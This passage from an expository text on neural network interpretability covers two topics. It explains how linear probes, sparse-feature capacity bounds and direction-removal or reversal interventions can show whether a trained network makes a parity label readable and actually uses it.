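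Hahn and colleagues also found that randomly initialized recurrent networks produce functions with lower block sensitivity than randomly chosen functions of the same seven bits. High sensitivity is therefore a reasonable way to choose natural labels that an untrained network may fail to make readable. But high sensitivity does not provide a ceiling like the one for parities, because the proof of that ceiling assumes uncorrelated labels on a known input distribution. Natural datasets can also contain shortcuts. For example, if the second text in an entailment task often reveals the answer, the label is less sensitive and easier to predict.

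Matched labels are another obstacle, since it is unclear what label would be as difficult as entailment but not needed by the model. A compromise is to write sentences that vary in many independent, balanced properties, such as the speaker, the tense and the place, and to train a language model on a switch task built from them. With 50 such properties and 5,120 activations, the average R² for three-way XORs could be at most 0.26. This limit is less strict than 0.051 but still well below a near-perfect score.

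### How sparsity changes the count

The ceilings assume balanced labels, but many features of text are rare, and a layer can make far more of these linearly readable. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many units a layer needs for a linear probe to read each of m features, when at most k of them are active at once. In their model, every feature has its own direction, and the activations are the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value. They prove that on the order of

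k² log m

units are enough and that no arrangement can do much better. With a nonlinear method of reading the features, about k log(m/k) units suffice.

The proof uses random directions for the features, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. An active feature therefore interferes only slightly with the probe for another, and the total interference stays small as long as few features are active. If k features are active and the total interference must stay below half the size of an active feature, the proof guarantees that N units can represent about e^(N/(16k²)) features.

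| Features active at once | Features guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10²⁷ |
| 2 | about 6 million |
| 3 | about 1,000 |

These guarantees come from one construction, and other arrangements may hold more features. They still show how quickly capacity falls as more features become active. In the parity design, about half of the 19,600 three-bit parities are +1 on any input, which is too many active features for the construction to help. The ceiling of 0.051 would no longer hold if the experimenter replaced the balanced bits with rare ones, so the design needs balanced labels.

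### Readable, learned and used

A high probe score on new inputs shows only that A is linearly readable from the layer. To conclude that training made it readable, the experimenter also needs low scores on the untrained, shuffled and lazily trained networks. If A then scores clearly higher than the 18 matched parities, that supports the narrower claim that training favoured A or the group of bits that defines it. None of these comparisons shows that later layers use A to produce the output. To test that, the experimenter has to change A in the activations and observe the effect on the output.

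A common intervention removes the probe's direction from the activations and measures the loss of accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses small networks trained on parity and other tasks to show why this can mislead. After the removal, a newly fitted probe matched the original probe's accuracy in every case Jiang checked. If a layer stores the same label in two places, a probe may find only one of them. Removing that copy can ruin the output or leave it intact, depending on which copy the later layers use, but the other copy remains in the layer either way.

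Jiang therefore removed one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance or he reached a fixed limit. As a control, he removed the same number of random directions. For the running parity of a bit string, removing single directions had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 percent. In Mamba-2, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, erasing the parity took an average of 66 directions. Removing them eliminated 97 percent of the network's advantage over chance, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. In one network based on the earlier Mamba architecture, however, removing 23 directions made the parity unreadable to linear probes, and the network still solved the task well. A linear probe can thus read a label at a layer even when the network doesn't need it there in linear form.

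The switch makes such tests more precise. If later layers depend on the erased copy of A, accuracy should fall to 50 percent when s = +1 and stay near 100 percent when s = −1, for an overall accuracy of 75 percent. A fall in both cases would suggest that the removal also damaged B or something else the network uses.

The experimenter can also reverse A instead of erasing it. Let v be the average of A times the activation vector h over many inputs. The edit replaces h with

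h − 2A·v.

If later layers use A along this direction, the output should flip when s = +1 and stay the same when s = −1. An edit of equal size for an unneeded parity such as x₁x₂x₄ should leave the output unchanged. If the layer also contains the product sA, the edit must reverse that component too. For the edit, v is a better choice than the probe's weights, because Garg and colleagues prove that the direction in which a layer stores a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction used to read it.

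A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Later layers might use a nonlinear form of A, or recompute A from bits 1 to 3 if these are still readable. The table lists the main patterns the full design could produce.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The probe reads A from the raw inputs. | The data make A easy to predict, so the experimenter has to repair the design. |
| The probe reads A equally well from the trained and untrained networks. | A is readable, but there is no evidence that training made it so. A score far above 0.051 suggests an error in the setup. |
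| The R² for A is about 0.25 on all inputs and near 0 when s = −1. | The layer may contain the output, without a separate representation of A. |
| A is readable only after training, and the 18 unneeded parities are equally readable. | Training strengthened the six bits, and random mixing can explain the rest. |
| Even when s = −1, A is much more readable than the 18 parities, and the untrained, shuffled and lazily trained networks all score low. | Training made A, or functions of the sum of its three bits, readable. |
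| In addition, reversing A flips the output when s = +1 but not when s = −1. | The network uses A at this layer. |
| A is readable only after training, but erasing it leaves the output unchanged. | Training made A readable, but the network does not need this linear form of it. |
| The network solves the task, but the probe cannot read A. | The network computes A in a later layer or represents it nonlinearly. |
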